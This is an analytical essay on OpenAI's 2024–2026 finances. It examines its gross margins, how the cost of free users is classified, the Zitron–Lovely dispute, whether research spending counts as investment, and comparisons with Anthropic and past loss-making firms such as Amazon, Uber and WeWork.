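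In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) argue that growth of this kind would normally slow as AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, because they run out of easy technical improvements and most of their likely customers have already adopted the product. Annual growth might then go from tripling to doubling, then to 50 percent, and eventually to the 20 or 30 percent of mature technology companies. They accept that fast growth could last longer, since each new level of AI ability could open another market, as coding agents did around the end of 2025, and growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has so far sped up. But they call it naive to extend the trend for years, because tripling annually would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy in about six years.

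The break-even date is very sensitive to small changes in these rates. If revenue tripled each year instead of multiplying by 3.53, and costs kept growing at their 2025 pace, revenue would take almost ten years to catch up with costs. It would by then be about $700 trillion, several times the size of the world economy, so in practice OpenAI would never break even. If revenue multiplied by less than 2.72 each year, the ratio of costs to revenue would get worse.

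It is more realistic to assume that both growth rates will fall, in which case future losses depend mostly on which falls first. Suppose OpenAI repeats its 2025 growth rates in 2026, and revenue then doubles in 2027 and grows by 50 percent in 2028. If costs grow at the same rates as revenue in 2027 and 2028, spending stays at about $2 per dollar of revenue and the loss reaches $139 billion in 2028. If costs slow down one year later than revenue, the 2028 loss is $366 billion and spending rises to $3.64 per dollar of revenue, more than in 2024. Such a delay is quite possible because OpenAI orders computing capacity years before it knows how much it will sell, although it could cancel or postpone some orders.

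OpenAI's own revenue forecast provides a more useful test than the trillion-dollar path. Under that forecast, revenue would grow from $13.07 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2030, an average of about 93 percent a year. To break even in 2030 on that revenue, OpenAI would have to limit growth in its total costs to about 59 percent a year, roughly a third of the 2025 rate. If costs grew by 70 percent a year, the company would lose about $133 billion in 2030, even if revenue matched the forecast.

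## Whether OpenAI makes money on serving its users

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber pays $20 a month and OpenAI spends $12 on computing to answer that person's questions. Each new subscriber then contributes $8 a month toward research and other costs that don't depend on the number of subscribers, and enough subscribers can cover those costs. If the computing costs $25 instead, each new subscriber adds $5 a month to the loss, and growth brings bankruptcy closer. People who expect OpenAI to outgrow its losses believe its situation resembles the first case, while Zitron argued for years that it resembled the second.

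Gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the cost of revenue, is the usual test of whether a company makes money on serving its users. OpenAI's gross margin was 28 percent ($1.05 billion) in 2024 and 43 percent ($5.57 billion) in 2025, computed from the leaked figures. Its gross margin on the revenue it added between the two years was 48 percent. Sevilla and colleagues put the typical gross margin of a software company at 60 to 80 percent, so OpenAI's was low for the industry, but it was positive and rising.

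Cost of revenue may not include all the computing that users consume, so these margins don't settle whether OpenAI makes money on serving them. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a company can record the cost of serving them as marketing.

### Lovely's case against Zitron

In a June 2026 article in Obsolete, Lovely argued that Zitron had disproved his own main claim by publishing the accounts, and collected Zitron's earlier statements. In October 2024, Zitron wrote that OpenAI was selling developers access to its models at a loss. In September 2025, he wrote that the average user's computing cost far more than the user brought in. Two months later, he said on a podcast that OpenAI's inference costs alone were "two or three times" its revenue.

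Lovely says a gross margin of 43 percent shows "definitively" that OpenAI makes far more from ChatGPT than it spends on serving all its users, including free ones. He does not argue that OpenAI is profitable or that its business model is good.

Zitron's ratio came from an earlier leak, which Zitron published in November 2025 in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. The leaked records showed what OpenAI spent on inference at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and the share of revenue it paid to Microsoft. The inference spending came to $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to The Decoder. If Microsoft received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, the payments implied revenue of at least $4.33 billion, half of the inference cost. This figure is a minimum because Microsoft passes some of its own AI revenue back to OpenAI, and that amount had already been subtracted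 from the leaked payments. OpenAI had about $4.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year alone.

The audited accounts rule out Zitron's ratio of inference costs to revenue. At three times revenue, inference would cost $39.2 billion, more than OpenAI's total costs. At twice revenue, it would cost $26.1 billion. Even if the $13.23 billion OpenAI reported for cost of revenue and marketing all went to inference, another $12.9 billion would have to come from the research budget. Only $8.59 billion of that budget remains after subtracting the $10.59 billion that Zitron himself attributes to training, and the remainder also has to cover researchers' pay.

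Zitron's figures for inference spending may still be right. OpenAI spent $5.02 billion on Azure inference in the first half of 2025, according to a passage from Zitron in Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025), which leaves $3.65 billion of the nine-month total for the third quarter. If OpenAI spent the same amount in the fourth quarter, the year's total was $12.3 billion, or 94 percent of revenue. If it spent a fifth more in the fourth quarter than in the third, the year's total equaled revenue.

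But OpenAI must have recorded part of its Azure inference spending as research. Its cost of revenue, marketing and administrative expenses to Microsoft totaled $6.62 billion for the whole year, about $2 billion less than its Azure inference spending in nine months. Some of that $2 billion was probably real research. Developers run unfinished models to test them and to produce training data, and a cloud provider may record that as inference even though no customer is involved. If the research budget also includes computing for ordinary users, the gross margin is overstated.

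Lovely makes two other arguments in replies to readers of Obsolete, but both are weak. He says investors see more detailed accounts and would not invest if OpenAI lost money on each customer. Yet Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, had a gross margin of minus 23 percent in the quarter ending in January 2026, and SpaceX still obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion, as The Information reported. Lovely also asks why OpenAI's models would write such long answers if the company lost money on every word. This argument could apply to developers, who pay by the amount of text. But subscribers pay a flat fee, so longer answers cost OpenAI money whatever its margin.

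### Zitron's reply

Zitron replied that OpenAI was probably improving its gross margin by hiding inference costs in the $5.73 billion it recorded as sales and marketing, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了*. He called the amount extremely abnormal because it exceeded Coca-Cola's annual marketing budget, and said OpenAI had clearly not spent it on advertising and salespeople.

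Marketing took an unusually high 44 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, whereas Facebook's peaked at 28 percent in 2008, according to Prof G Media's *Inside OpenAI's leaked financials*. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 27 to 35 percent for the large software companies Adobe, Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow. At 35 percent, OpenAI would have spent about $4.6 billion. A young company trying to win business customers could spend more than that, so the amount is suspicious but not conclusive. Some commentators took it at face value. Prof G Media, for example, described all of it as advertising and pointed out that it exceeded global spending on podcast ads.

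Recording the cost of serving free users as marketing may be normal accounting rather than "hiding" it. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter who runs an inference company wrote that companies usually record free use under sales and marketing because it is in effect a cost of acquiring customers. Another commenter added that a company could assign part of that cost to research if free users' data helped improve its models. The Information reports that some AI startups record part of their inference costs as marketing, which raises their gross margins but doesn't change their total losses.

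Lovely replied by quoting the same April 2026 article in The Information. It says that OpenAI includes the cost of inference for nonpaying users in its cost of goods sold (another name for cost of revenue) "by default", while Anthropic lists it separately. If the audited accounts follow the same practice, the 43 percent margin already accounts for the cost of inference for all ChatGPT users. But The Information may have been describing the figures OpenAI shows to investors, which can differ from the audited ones.

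### What free users cost

By the end of March 2026, ChatGPT had 55 million subscribers, according to Rolfes. That count may include people who paid nothing, since OpenAI gave users in India a free year of its cheap ChatGPT Go plan. Zitron wrote in *Where's Your Ed At* that he could not confirm whether OpenAI counts them. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*.

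*Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026), an article in The Information, uses OpenAI's financial forecasts to divide the company's $8.4 billion in 2025 inference costs into $4.5 billion for paying customers and $3.9 billion for everyone else. The $3.9 billion is about $4.50 a year for each of roughly 860 million free users. Even if all of the $4.5 billion had gone to serving 50 million ChatGPT subscribers and none to developers, each subscriber would have cost about $7.50 a month, well under the $20 price of the standard plan. Both averages are somewhat too low because OpenAI had fewer users for most of 2025.

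Revenue was therefore almost three times the cost of computing for paying customers. OpenAI internally tracks its "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that this margin rose from about 35 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent at the end of that year and 70 percent in October 2025. The $4.5 billion implies an average of 66 percent for 2025, which is consistent with those margins. These figures make Zitron's claim that OpenAI loses money on its typical paying customer hard to defend, though they come from OpenAI's internal documents and not from the audit.

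Rolfes seems to contradict them by estimating that each paid user costs $78 to $89 a month to serve, which would mean that only the most expensive plans cover their costs. But he multiplies revenue per subscriber by OpenAI's total spending per dollar of revenue, so his figure includes research, marketing and administration as well as the cost of serving users.

Inference, including for free users, cost $8.4 billion, or 64 percent of revenue. OpenAI also reported an adjusted gross margin of 33 percent to investors, which implies costs of about $8.8 billion. The audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If the $8.4 billion is right, OpenAI recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference outside cost of revenue, and more if cost of revenue also includes customer support or payments to partners.

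The adjusted margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, while the audited margin rose from 28 to 43 percent. If OpenAI recorded a growing amount of free users' computing costs as marketing, that would explain why the margins moved in opposite directions and help explain why marketing spending rose by 416 percent.

### Evidence from the marketing line

Sevilla and colleagues suspected before the leak that OpenAI counted free users' inference as sales and marketing. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, nearly double the amount for all of 2024. That implies a 2024 total of just over $1 billion, but The Information had earlier reported only $300 million. They reasoned that the 2025 figure included free users' inference and the $300 million did not.

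They were right that the $300 million left something out, since the audited amount for 2024 was $1.11 billion. But the missing $0.8 billion could be largely the pay of sales staff rather than computing, because the report with the $300 million figure listed employees' salaries separately and excluded their pay in shares.

The payments to Microsoft suggest otherwise. Microsoft received 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only $527 million of its marketing expenses. If Microsoft also received 81 percent of the spending on free users' computing, the marketing line contained at most about $0.65 billion of such computing. For the marketing line to contain the whole $3.9 billion, other suppliers must have provided at least $3.4 billion of it. OpenAI did use other suppliers; according to Sacra, a Texas data center with Oracle's cloud equipment was already running some of OpenAI's inference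 by mid-2025. Still, it would be odd if OpenAI served paying users mostly through Microsoft and free users mostly through other suppliers.

### Microsoft's share of revenue

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent, though Sevilla and colleagues note that neither company has publicly confirmed the rate. At that rate, the payment would be $2.6 billion for 2025. If OpenAI's cost of revenue excludes this payment, including it would cut the gross margin from 43 to 23 percent.

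OpenAI's cost of revenue probably already includes the share of revenue it pays to Microsoft. Sevilla and colleagues write that American accounting rules would normally place these payments there, and the leaked figures support this. The payments that Zitron reported in November 2025 came to about $0.87 billion in nine months, too much to fit within OpenAI's marketing and administrative expenses to Microsoft for the whole year. They are also unlikely to be counted as research. OpenAI could have subtracted them from revenue instead, but the 43 percent margin would still reflect them.

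If cost of revenue includes Microsoft's full 20 percent share of revenue, the audited and adjusted figures match. Taking the $3.9 billion spent on free users out of the $8.8 billion in adjusted costs leaves $4.9 billion, and adding Microsoft's $2.6 billion gives the $7.5 billion in the accounts. That would mean Zitron is right that the cost of computing for free users is counted as marketing. But the match could be a coincidence. The payments to Microsoft that Zitron reported were only about 10 to 13 percent of revenue, and nobody has published the exact definition of the adjusted margin.

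Whether to count Microsoft's share in the margin depends on what the margin is meant to measure. Sevilla and colleagues leave it out because it divides the profits between two companies and has little to do with what AI costs to run. OpenAI's shareholders do bear it, but it should matter less over time. According to Rolfes, a deal the two companies renegotiated in April 2026 caps the total of these payments through 2030 at $38 billion.

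OpenAI's other arrangements with partners complicate comparisons with competitors. The technology analyst Evans (2026) explains that Anthropic reports its revenue before subtracting payments to the partners that run its models, whereas OpenAI reports it after. If a partner sells $100 of AI services and keeps $80, a company that records the whole sale has $100 of revenue, $80 of costs and a 20 percent margin. A company that records only its own share has $20 of revenue, no costs and a 100 percent margin, although it earned the same $20. The effect on OpenAI's overall margin is much smaller because it uses the second method for only some of its sales.

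### How far the margin could fall

The table shows OpenAI's 2025 gross margin if various amounts of free users' computing are in the marketing line and belong in cost of revenue (computed from the leaked figures, in billions of dollars):

| Assumption | Amount moved | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue already includes all free users | 0 | 7.50 | 43% |
| Microsoft's part of free computing is the same as its part of cost of revenue | 0.65 | 8.15 | 38% |
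| Rolfes's estimate of the free-user subsidy | 2.9 | 10.40 | 20% |
| Muppidi's figure for free users, rounded up | 4.0 | 11.50 | 12% |
| The whole marketing line is computing | 5.73 | 13.23 | minus 1% |

Rolfes would not move his $2.9 billion, because he considers it part of the costs used to calculate the 33 percent margin. He does not explain why his figure is $1 billion lower than Muppidi's.

Computing cannot account for the whole line, since OpenAI also employed salespeople and bought a Super Bowl commercial. The realistic range for the margin is therefore 12 to 43 percent. Lovely's statement that OpenAI makes far more than it costs to serve everyone is fair at 43 percent but exaggerated at 12 percent, which would have left only $1.57 billion for everything else. If the research budget also included $1.57 billion of computing for ordinary users, that 12 percent margin would fall to zero.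 This is possible, since OpenAI seems to have recorded $2 billion or more of Azure inference as research, but only if every uncertain item turns out to be unfavorable to the company.

Averages also hide large differences among subscribers. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that the gross margin on a subscriber who uses only a quarter of a plan's limit can be minus 25 percent. One of Obsolete's readers gave the example of a $200 plan that allows $4,000 worth of use at the prices developers pay. A quarter of that is $1,000 worth of use. SemiAnalysis assumed that developers pay four times what the computing costs, so serving this subscriber would cost the company $250, a loss of $50. DSHR's Blog considers that assumption implausible. If developers paid only twice the cost, the loss would be $300.

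OpenAI can lose money on heavy users and still have a healthy average margin if most subscribers use little of what they pay for. These losses become a problem if growth comes mainly from heavy users, such as programmers who leave coding tools running all day. The 2025 accounts show that the average margin rose while revenue more than tripled, but not which customers produced the increase.

### The cost of winning customers

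Some of Obsolete's readers objected that Lovely ignored marketing. One, who had worked in startups for more than a decade, argued that what matters is how much a customer brings in over the years compared with the cost of winning that customer. Another noticed that including marketing turned a surplus into a deficit in both years. Revenue fell short of the combined cost of revenue and marketing by about $0.06 billion in 2024 and $0.16 billion in 2025.

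This objection is stronger than Zitron's because it does not depend on how OpenAI classifies free users' computing. Moving that expense between the cost of serving customers and the cost of finding new ones changes the gross margin but not the sum of the two costs. In both years, the two costs together used up all of OpenAI's revenue, leaving nothing for research.

The objection matters because subscribers leave, so OpenAI can't stop spending on marketing once it has enough of them. Sevilla and colleagues expect marketing to grow more slowly than revenue, which is why they consider gross margin the better guide to long-run profits. But Rolfes reports that 41 percent of subscribers leave within a year, and at that rate the average subscriber stays for about two and a half years. At his low estimate of $33 of revenue a month and a margin of 43 percent, a subscriber brings in about $415 over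 that time after computing costs. OpenAI would then need about 14 million new subscribers to earn back its 2025 marketing expenses. The real number is higher because some of the $33 comes from developers, not subscribers.

OpenAI has not published how many new subscribers it won in 2025. It seems to have gained about 5 million, net of cancellations, between February and the end of March 2026, so winning 14 million in a year is possible. But OpenAI has to replace two-fifths of its subscribers every year, so it cannot simply stop marketing.

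Advertising could also come to cover the cost of serving free users. OpenAI's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in August 2026, according to Sacra. That is about a fifth of the $4.8 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on inference for nonpaying users in 2026. The company forecasts that this cost will rise only slightly, to about $5 billion in 2030, while its total inference costs grow to roughly $85 billion. If that is right, the accounting for free users will matter much less by then. Muppidi reports that OpenAI expects a gross margin of about 67 percent in 2030, but the company missed its 2025 target of 46 percent.

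### What the notes would have to disclose

Three disclosures by OpenAI would resolve most of the dispute. The first is whether its cost of revenue includes computing for nonpaying users and, if not, how much of that computing it records as marketing. The second is how it divides costs between research and inference when the same servers do both. The third is where it records Microsoft's share of its revenue and how much it paid Microsoft.

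The audited statements may already contain some of this information. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total advertising expense, usually in the notes. If OpenAI's was $4 billion, the marketing line could include little of the cost of computing for free users. If it was $0.5 billion, the line could include all of that cost, unless pay for sales staff was extremely high. Zitron has the documents, so he may be able to settle this before OpenAI does. Rolfes expects the company's public filing for its stock offering to leave out revenue by type of customer and the cost of inference per unit of text.

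## The argument that the losses are an investment

OpenAI's executives accept that the company loses money. They say it is spending now on products that will earn far more later. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that "if we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company", according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). The full argument has four premises:

1. Most of the loss is research, which builds future products.
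2. Each model earns back what it cost to develop. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has argued this about AI companies in general.
3. More computing brings more revenue, as both Altman and Friar, the finance chief, maintain.
4. Investors who funded long losses at companies such as Amazon and Uber later made a great deal of money.

If all four are true, a large loss is a reason for optimism, and cutting it would be a mistake.

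### Research as an investment

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, equal to 92 percent of its operating loss. (This percentage and the other results for 2024 and 2025 below are calculated from the figures that Zitron published.) Under accounting rules, research spending also reduces reported profit sooner than other investments do. If a carmaker spends $10 billion on a factory that will last 20 years, it records the factory as an asset and deducts $500 million a year as an expense. If it spends $10 billion on research, American rules generally require it to deduct the whole amount immediately. The accounting standards board adopted this rule in 1974 because it considered the future benefits of research too uncertain to count as an asset. A failed experiment is usually worth nothing, whereas a company can sell a factory it no longer needs.

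This makes a company with a growing research budget look less profitable than it would if it could spread the cost. The table shows what OpenAI's 2025 operating loss would have been if it had spread each dollar of research evenly over the time the research stayed useful, assuming steady spending within each year (in billions of dollars):

| Useful life of research | Research expense in 2025 | Operating loss in 2025 |
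|---|---|---|
| None (the actual rule) | 19.18 | 20.92 |
| Four months | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| One year | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Three years | at least 5.8 | at least 7.5 |

The three-year figures are minimums because the leak does not cover research before 2024.

The right lifetime is hard to determine. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only about four months, and Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses value quickly. But the methods researchers develop can outlast any one model. OpenAI's early reasoning models, for example, probably contributed to GPT-5. A lifetime of about a year seems reasonable for the whole budget, and almost three-quarters of the loss would remain.

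Altman's claim that OpenAI would be very profitable without training does not match its audited 2025 results. OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after the cost of revenue, but it spent $7.30 billion on marketing and administration. Without any research spending, it would still have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. If it had cut only its $10.59 billion of research expenses to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly training, it would have lost about $10.3 billion.

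Altman may have been leaving out pay in shares. Sevilla and colleagues assume that 40 percent of it goes to staff who run the products, or about $2.4 billion for the year. Without that expense and without research, OpenAI would have made a profit of about $0.7 billion, or 5 percent of revenue. A defender could also count some marketing spending as investment, since customers who joined in 2025 may keep paying for years. With both adjustments, the company looks profitable before research, but this calculation excludes most of its spending.

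Another problem is that some research may not be optional. If customers follow the best model, as Edwards argued, OpenAI has to spend part of its research budget just to maintain its position, and only the rest is investment. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large that part is. Suppose it was $7.81 billion in 2025, the same as the whole research budget for 2024. Without the investment, OpenAI would still have lost about $9.6 billion that year. Altman told the reporters that OpenAI could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it needed to, but he gave no figures.

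### Whether each model earns back its cost

Amodei's argument is that a company can lose more every year while every model it makes is profitable. He explained it to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in the podcast episode Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. His example, which Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes at length, goes as follows (in billions of dollars):

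| Year | Revenue from the model trained a year earlier | Cost of training the next model | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Each model brings in twice what it cost, but its revenue arrives in the same year as the much larger bill for its successor.

The result depends on *r*, the revenue a model brings in per dollar of training cost, and *g*, the factor by which training costs grow each year. If last year's model cost *C* to train, this year's revenue is *rC* and this year's training cost is *gC*, so the company makes (*r* − *g*)*C*. In the example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the company loses eight times what it spent on training the year before. If training costs stopped growing, *g* would be 1, and the company would make a profit equal to the previous year's training cost. A model is profitable whenever *r* is above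 1, however fast training costs grow.

Amodei expects the growth in training costs to end in one of two ways. Models may become so large that companies can't make them any larger, which would leave a very profitable business. Or models may stop improving, in which case the company will have spent a lot on the last one for nothing. In the example, the first two models make $1.1 billion between them, and the company would lose about nine times that amount if the $10 billion model brought in nothing.

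Dubach points out that the example also depends on customers valuing each new model enough to pay for it. Revenue has to grow tenfold from one model to the next, which may not happen if open-source models become nearly as good within six months.

Amodei's example leaves out the cost of inference, but he included it in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on training and half on serving customers. The customers pay $150 billion, so the company makes $50 billion before its other costs. Such a company covers its computing costs if its gross margin (here 67 percent) is larger than the share of its computing spending that goes to training (here 50 percent).

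OpenAI did not meet this condition in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues put its spending on research computing at $8.3 billion, and Muppidi put its spending on inference at $8.4 billion, so about half of its computing spending went to research. Its margin after inference was 36 percent and its audited gross margin was 43 percent, both less than half. Computing alone cost OpenAI $3.6 billion more than it earned in revenue.

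In the same interview, Amodei said that AI companies make losses when they overestimate demand, because they have to order computing in advance. That doesn't explain OpenAI's loss in 2025, when demand was higher than the company had expected, according to The Decoder.

Patel objected that a company can't separate a model from its successor. If it stopped training, he said, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. The example partly allows for this, since each model earns money for only one year. Patel's objection matters more for the future Amodei describes, in which training costs level off, because a company that stops increasing its training budget could lose its customers to a competitor that keeps increasing its own.

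Amodei replied that AI will have only three or four large developers, as cloud computing does, because entering the market costs so much. When a market has few sellers, each can limit its expansion enough to keep prices above cost and make some profit. He added that AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do. His forecast about competition is plausible, but the 2025 accounts can't confirm it.

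### The GPT-5 study

Sevilla and colleagues tested Amodei's claim on GPT-5 before the leak. They could not separate one model's sales from the rest, so they counted everything OpenAI sold from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's on 11 December. They estimated revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that, and Microsoft's share of revenue would have turned the result into a loss.

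They then compared the gross profit with the cost of research, assuming that work on GPT-5 started when OpenAI released its previous major model, o3, in April. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research, two and a half times the gross profit from the four months after it. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months as the main model to pay for itself, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

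The study assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, less than the $19.18 billion in the accounts. It also assumed a lower gross margin than the audited one. These differences roughly cancel out, because with the audited figures the research would cost about $6.7 billion and the gross profit would be about $2.6 billion. GPT-5 would still have earned back about two-fifths of its cost.

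The choice of dates matters more. Counting earlier research that contributed to GPT-5 would raise the model's cost, while assigning some of the spending to later models would lower it. When Sevilla and colleagues also included GPT-5.2, the combined gross profit by February 2026 was about $4 billion, against research costs of more than $7 billion. They thought the models might break even with three more months of sales.

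A cruder check compares gross profit with the previous year's research spending, which avoids choosing dates for a particular model. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.57 billion, about 71 percent of the $7.81 billion it spent on research in 2024. In the terms of Amodei's example, *r* after subtracting inference costs was 0.71, and *g* was 2.46. Because *r* was below 1, OpenAI would have lost money even if its research budget had stopped growing. Research from 2024 may still be bringing in revenue in 2026, which would improve the result. But if the gross margin was 12 percent, the low end of the realistic range, gross profit covered 20 percent of the previous year's research.

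The check can be repeated when OpenAI publishes its 2026 accounts. At its 2025 gross margin, OpenAI would need about $45 billion of revenue in 2026 to cover its 2025 research spending. Its revenue will almost certainly fall short, since the annualized figure was only about $50 billion in October, according to Landymore, and lower earlier in the year. A higher margin could make up the difference.

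Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a model that loses money can still help the company attract customers and raise money for the next one, which may earn much more. Some of the research also carries over to later models. They see several ways for OpenAI to increase its margins. Advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users, and the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling. They consider it "very possible" that AI companies will become profitable, but acknowledge that research costs could grow as fast as revenue.

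Epoch AI, which published the study, discloses commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that none of them reviewed or endorsed the study. Epoch revised the estimates in March 2026 after hearing from people familiar with the matter. The main finding is unfavorable to both Altman and Amodei, so the relationships are more reason for caution about the study's optimistic ending than about its calculations.

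Anthropic's results now support Amodei's argument better than OpenAI's do. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, based on the company's IPO filing. Computing and infrastructure, including training for later models, cost about $8.9 billion in those six months (computed from quarterly figures in Sacra). That left $7.4 billion, well above the 2025 training costs. Researchers' pay and other costs would reduce this surplus, but it is large enough that Anthropic's 2025 models probably earned back their cost.

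### Whether more computing brings more revenue

In an article on OpenAI's website, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, compared OpenAI's computing capacity with its annualized revenue. She measured capacity in gigawatts, the amount of electrical power the computers can use. The last column is computed from her figures:

| | Capacity (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue (billions) | Revenue per gigawatt (billions) |
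|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 | $10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 | $10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 | about $10.5 |

Friar wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more computing would have brought in customers faster.

The figures for computing and revenue match closely, but three years of data can't show whether one caused the other. Anything else that tripled every year would match just as well. Rising sales could have led to the growth in computing, because a company with more customers orders more capacity and can raise money for it more easily. Friar herself writes that revenue funds the next round of computing. Better models could also have increased both sales and the use of computing.

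The best evidence for her explanation is that OpenAI has run short of computing power. Axios reports that developers' use of its models doubled within 48 hours of GPT-5's release and that the company did not have enough capacity to meet demand. OpenAI would probably sell more if it had more computers. But the shortage shows only that people want the service at its current price, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

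In a Big Technology Podcast interview quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI’s Bet On Profitability*, Altman said that concern about spending would be reasonable if OpenAI had a lot of computing it couldn't use profitably. This is a fair test, but the result would come late, because building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). By the time computers sat idle, the company would already have ordered many more.

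Anthropic's results suggest that the amount of computing only partly explains revenue, because its revenue per dollar spent on computing roughly tripled in six months. The figure rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 two quarters later, Tully reports. It then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, a drop Anthropic attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra.

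Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, gave a similar account in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) of added computing costs $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Friar's figures work out to about $10 million per megawatt for OpenAI in 2025. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Friar's includes capacity used for training, but even doubling hers would leave a large gap. A company's revenue per megawatt depends heavily on how good its models are and who its customers are.

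Even if Friar is right about the cause, the loss will shrink only if computing gets cheaper or brings in more revenue per gigawatt, and revenue per gigawatt barely rose in her figures. Altman expects the share of computing that serves customers to grow until the revenue from it covers the cost of training. He told Axios that OpenAI could spend $300 billion and sell $400 billion of services, or 75 cents of spending per dollar of sales. In 2025, inference and research computing together cost about $1.28 per dollar of sales.

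### Other companies that lost money for years

The last premise is the one investors know best. Amazon and Uber both lost money for years, critics doubted both, and both became very profitable. Sevilla and colleagues use Uber as their main example and say that OpenAI is "thriving" by comparison because its revenue is growing so fast. But other companies with large early losses went bankrupt:

| | Period | Losses in the period | Outcome |
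|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1994–2002 | about $3 billion | First annual profit in 2003 |
| Webvan | 1996–2001 | about $0.8 billion | Bankrupt in 2001 |
| Uber | 2009–2022 | about $32 billion | Operating profit in 2023 |
| WeWork | 2010–2023 | more than $15 billion | Bankrupt in 2023 |
| OpenAI | 2024–2025 | $29.7 billion | Still making losses |

The OpenAI figure is its operating loss for two years, so it excludes the revaluation of investors' rights. The other figures are accumulated net losses, and Uber's includes changes in the value of its stakes in other companies. Even so, OpenAI lost almost as much in two years as Uber did in 14, and it had another $27.9 billion in adjusted operating losses in the first nine months of 2026. Senator Warren's letter quoted a report that OpenAI was losing money faster than almost any other startup in Silicon Valley's history.

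OpenAI also expects much larger losses before 2030, when it forecasts a profit. Lovely, in Obsolete, compared the $115 billion OpenAI expected to burn with Uber's $31.5 billion, the most any company had burned before becoming profitable. 鲍 reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI expected to burn more than $278 billion by 2030, nearly nine times Uber's total.

A larger loss can still be a good investment if the market is large enough to repay it. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was already more than four times Amazon's in 2000. The two companies also spent their money on different things, which is a more serious problem for the comparison.

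Amazon lost much of its money on warehouses, marketing and stakes in other internet companies that failed. It sold goods for more than it paid for them, and customers usually paid Amazon before Amazon paid its suppliers, so growth brought in cash. When investors became less patient after 2000, Amazon closed warehouses, dismissed staff and spent less on technology, and its sales kept rising.

Uber spent heavily on passenger discounts and driver bonuses. Drivers supplied the cars, so Uber needed little equipment to expand into a new city. It later raised prices and gave up its expensive research on self-driving cars, which its passengers did not need. Both companies could therefore cut what was causing their losses and keep their customers. OpenAI would find that harder, because it spends most of its money on research and its customers can switch to a competitor with a better model.

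The failed companies had different weaknesses. Webvan, an online grocer, built large automated warehouses before it had enough orders to keep them busy. WeWork rented offices on long leases and let them to customers who could leave after a few months, so it still owed rent when they left. OpenAI is in a much stronger position than Webvan was, because it has hundreds of millions of users and often can't meet demand. WeWork is a closer parallel, because OpenAI also makes long commitments to suppliers while its subscribers can cancel every month. Friar responds that OpenAI's contracts are flexible and that it commits money in stages as demand appears.

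A business can also succeed too late to benefit its original investors. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999, less than a year after starting service. New owners bought the satellites for about $25 million and eventually built a profitable business. Even Amazon's share price fell by more than 90 percent after 1999, and people who had bought at the peak needed about ten years to recover their money.

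Anthropic is the closest comparison because it has the same kinds of costs as OpenAI. Tully reports that it made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, although that figure excludes pay in shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. An AI developer can evidently pay for most of its research from sales while growing quickly, which makes OpenAI's losses harder to justify as necessary to compete. Anthropic reported $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $10 billion, after spending far less of its investors' money.

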